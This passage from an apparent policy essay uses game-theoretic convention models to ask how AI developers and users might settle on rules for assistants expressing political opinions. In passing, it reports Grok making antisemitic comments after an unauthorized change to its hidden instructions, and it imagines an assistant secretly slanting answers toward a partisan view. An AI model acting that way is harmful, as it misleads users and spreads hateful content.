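The four-developer example reproduces Gaus's claim that diversity can help agreement. On average, Q, S and T value R1 at 4 and R2 at 8. If all three held exactly those values and P never revised, Q would compare 4 × 48 = 192 from R1 with 8 × 30 = 240 from R2 and stay with R2. S and T would compare 192 with 296 and also stay. The group remains divided unless somebody on the R2 side has a more moderate view.

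It also matters which developer is the moderate one. If Q and T exchanged opinions, T would be the moderate one, but it would compare 5 × 48 = 240 with 7 × 37 = 259 and stay on R2. Q can start the cascade partly because it is large. A large developer has fewer outside users on its own side, so it needs a smaller share on the other side before it switches.

Among thousands of people, someone will usually be at each threshold, so a modeler can rely on the overall spread of opinion. With only four companies, the outcome may depend on a single executive at Q. Gaus's result could therefore hold among developers, but there are too few rule-setters to treat it as a general tendency.

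Users are numerous and varied enough for Gaus's cascades, and their opinions about R1 and R2 might well spread from person to person. But a shift in opinion toward R2 does not by itself change the rule, because users' assistants still follow whatever rule their developers chose.

Developers do ask users what they think. When OpenAI compared the public's views with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking made by applying the Model Spec, people agreed with the rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, and OpenAI adopted some changes as a result. Such consultation gives users real influence, but when it reports averages, it leaves out the spread of opinion that makes diversity useful in Gaus's game. The result may therefore hold for what users come to favor, but their feedback is too weak for it to hold for the rule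 itself.

The effect of diversity among AI agents is mostly untested, because most experiments use copies of one model. The copies' memories come to differ, which affected which letter the group adopted, but this is not evidence that agents with conflicting preferences agree more easily. To test that, researchers would have to mix models from several developers and give them reasons to prefer different rules.

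### Speed

A cascade among the four developers takes two rounds of switching if P keeps its rule. At OpenAI's average of 103 days between updates, two rounds would take about seven months, plus up to three more for the models' behavior to match the text. Anthropic's constitutions were 32 months apart, and at that pace two rounds would take more than five years. Both estimates assume that developers reconsider the rule on political opinions at every update, but they don't.

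Developers can also change what a model does much faster than this, sometimes within days. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automatic monitoring had flagged more of its output. The following month, according to Chan, an unauthorized change to the hidden instructions of xAI's Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. Deciding what a model should do takes longer, and the number of rounds in a simulation doesn't measure how long.

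Because developers revise their rules deliberately, they can also skip the rounds. Q, S and T could quickly work out the whole cascade and switch together, or all four could negotiate. Gaus's players can only respond to each other one step at a time, so his result on speed doesn't carry over to developers.

Users can form expectations very quickly. The user in the Bayesian example was almost certain about R1 after ten conversations with one assistant. But the developer decides when she has a new rule to learn. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. If the newer models had followed a different rule, millions of people could have encountered it on the same day, without any of them persuading another. How quickly users learn a rule is a poor guide to how soon it will change, again because their feedback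 to developers is weak.

The result on speed applies best to AI agents, since fifteen rounds of short messages may take only minutes. But the agents in the naming game had no instruction about which letter to use. If a developer has told its agents to follow R1, they have much less to agree on. Fast convergence is therefore most likely on matters that developers forgot to specify, such as how one agent should phrase a request to another. People may not notice such a convention until it is well established.

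### Stability

In most of the models, a shared rule lasts because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. A developer can keep a rule for other reasons. OpenAI, for example, has publicly promised never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise is one of what it calls its red-line principles, which thezvi found unchanged in the October 2026 version of the document that contains them. Such a promise makes a company more like P when P never revises. OpenAI can still rewrite the promise, but people can see if it does because the document is public.

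A developer can also abandon a rule that still suits its rivals, because a new product may need different rules or new management may want them. The payoffs in the four-developer example stay fixed, so the stability of an equilibrium is a poor guide to what a company will do when its circumstances change. OpenAI, for example, has repeatedly extended its Spec as its models gained new abilities.

Governments can do some of the enforcement that Axelrod's agents had to do themselves. Chan describes two examples. A European Union code of practice has developers submit their specs to the EU's AI Office, and a US executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and "transparent about ideological judgments".

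Neither clearly favors R1 or R2. An assistant that labels its opinions is transparent about them, so both rules could meet that requirement, though an agency wanting strict neutrality would probably prefer R1. The order would more clearly exclude an assistant that presented its maker's politics as fact. The European code may also require developers to document how well their models follow a rule, but Chan thinks this duty probably covers only behavior related to large-scale risks.

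Enforcement can also weaken a rule. Chan warns that developers who must prove their models comply may write vaguer specs or leave out whatever is hard to achieve. Axelrod's simulation doesn't capture this, because its agents can obey or break a norm but can't rewrite it. A developer under pressure over political slant could comply perfectly by promising only that its assistant will be "appropriately balanced". For developers, stability depends more on outside enforcement than on the payoffs from matching, and someone has to check that the rule being enforced still means the same thing.

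Users' expectations last as long as their assistants keep behaving in the same way, so how stable they are depends on the developer. OpenAI's consultation is better evidence that users accept a rule, but it found the most disagreement in the area that includes political content.

The estimate that 100 agents would take 10²⁵ rounds to leave a convention is based on the agents making errors independently. If AI agents are copies of one model, a faulty update may affect all of them at once. If that happened on average once in 1,000 rounds, the group would leave its convention after about 1,000 rounds, however large it was. Because the agents are copies, a developer can also correct all of them at once.

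The error rate also matters. With ten agents, raising it from 5 to 13 percent would cut the average wait for four simultaneous errors from about 970 rounds to about 32. The model shouldn't use GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13 percent failure rate on Guo and Wolfe's tests, because failing a test about haiku doesn't mean following R2. A developer could measure the right rate by giving its agents R1 as an instruction and counting how often they break it after hearing other agents' opinions. Until then, the result on stability doesn't show whether a norm among AI agents would be stable, because the AI models tested so far differed too widely.

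### Whether everyone needs the same rule

All of this matters only if people gain from having one rule. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*, argue that they often don't. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and doubt an assumption they see in much work on AI alignment, that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they could discuss it under ideal conditions. They want AI systems to fit the context they are used in, communities to be able to customize them, and authority over them to be spread across many bodies. They fear that a single set of values for everyone would provoke resistance and erode trust.

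The four-developer example partly supports them. Suppose each developer's own users count as partners, and compare the split with the two uniform outcomes.

| Developer | P on R1, the rest on R2 | Everyone on R1 | Everyone on R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 432 | 900 | 300 |
| Q | 364 | 500 | 700 |
| S | 416 | 400 | 800 |
| T | 468 | 300 | 900 |

Everyone prefers either uniform outcome to having no shared rule, which has a payoff of zero, so both rules are eligible. But P does worse under a uniform R2 than under the split, and S and T do worse under a uniform R1. As in Gaus's divided group, each form of uniformity gives somebody grounds to reject it if the alternative is two working communities. However, these are the developers' payoffs, and the public's might be quite different.

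Communities also differ in their practical needs. Chan notes that a company which builds a product on someone else's model often knows more than the model's developer about what its users need, and has more reason to write detailed rules for them. OpenAI made a similar argument about style in October 2026, when it removed most of its detailed style guidance because the best way to respond varies with a person's language, culture and preferences.

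The first argument for uniform rules is that they make assistants more predictable. If each assistant had its own rule about political opinions, someone who used one at work, another at home and a third on a government website would have to learn three rules, and might mistake an opinion for a neutral summary. Auditors could compare assistants more easily if they all followed the same rule. AI agents from different developers will also deal with each other, and an agent designed to receive balanced summaries could pass on an opinion by mistake.

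People also argue for uniformity because one community's rule can affect everyone else. If R2 lets a popular assistant sway its users' votes, people who chose R1 have to live under the resulting government. This is a serious objection to letting each community choose, but it gives those people a reason to want R1 everywhere, and a uniform R2 would not help them. Supporters of R2 may likewise want R2 everywhere if they think silent assistants leave voters poorly informed. Pointing to effects on outsiders therefore makes each side more eager to win without bringing them closer to agreement.

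If every developer copied one spec, a mistake in it would reach all users at once, and nobody would have practical experience of an alternative. Gaus made this point about moral monoculture, and it is stronger when a few documents guide the behavior of so many systems.

Gaus's polycentric order, in which only some rules hold everywhere, suggests that some AI rules could be universal while others vary. The strongest candidates for universal rules are those that let people see which of the other rules applies to them. An assistant that labels its opinions, and says when someone has set it to take a side, lets a person move between R1 and R2 without being misled. The user in Clubic's example, who gets both sides unless he asks for one, is protected in this way because his assistant can't secretly give him a partisan answer on the assumption that he would be happier with it.

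This division leaves part of the dispute in place. OpenAI still decides which settings to offer and what its assistant does for the probably many people who never change them. A parent may also want a say in the setting her child's school has chosen. But these disagreements are narrower than the original one, and some can be tested. Researchers could give R1 to some schools and R2 to others, then ask whether pupils can tell an assistant's opinion from a fact and whether they are confused when they meet the other rule elsewhere. If the two groups did equally well, predictability would be a weak reason for making every school use the same rule.
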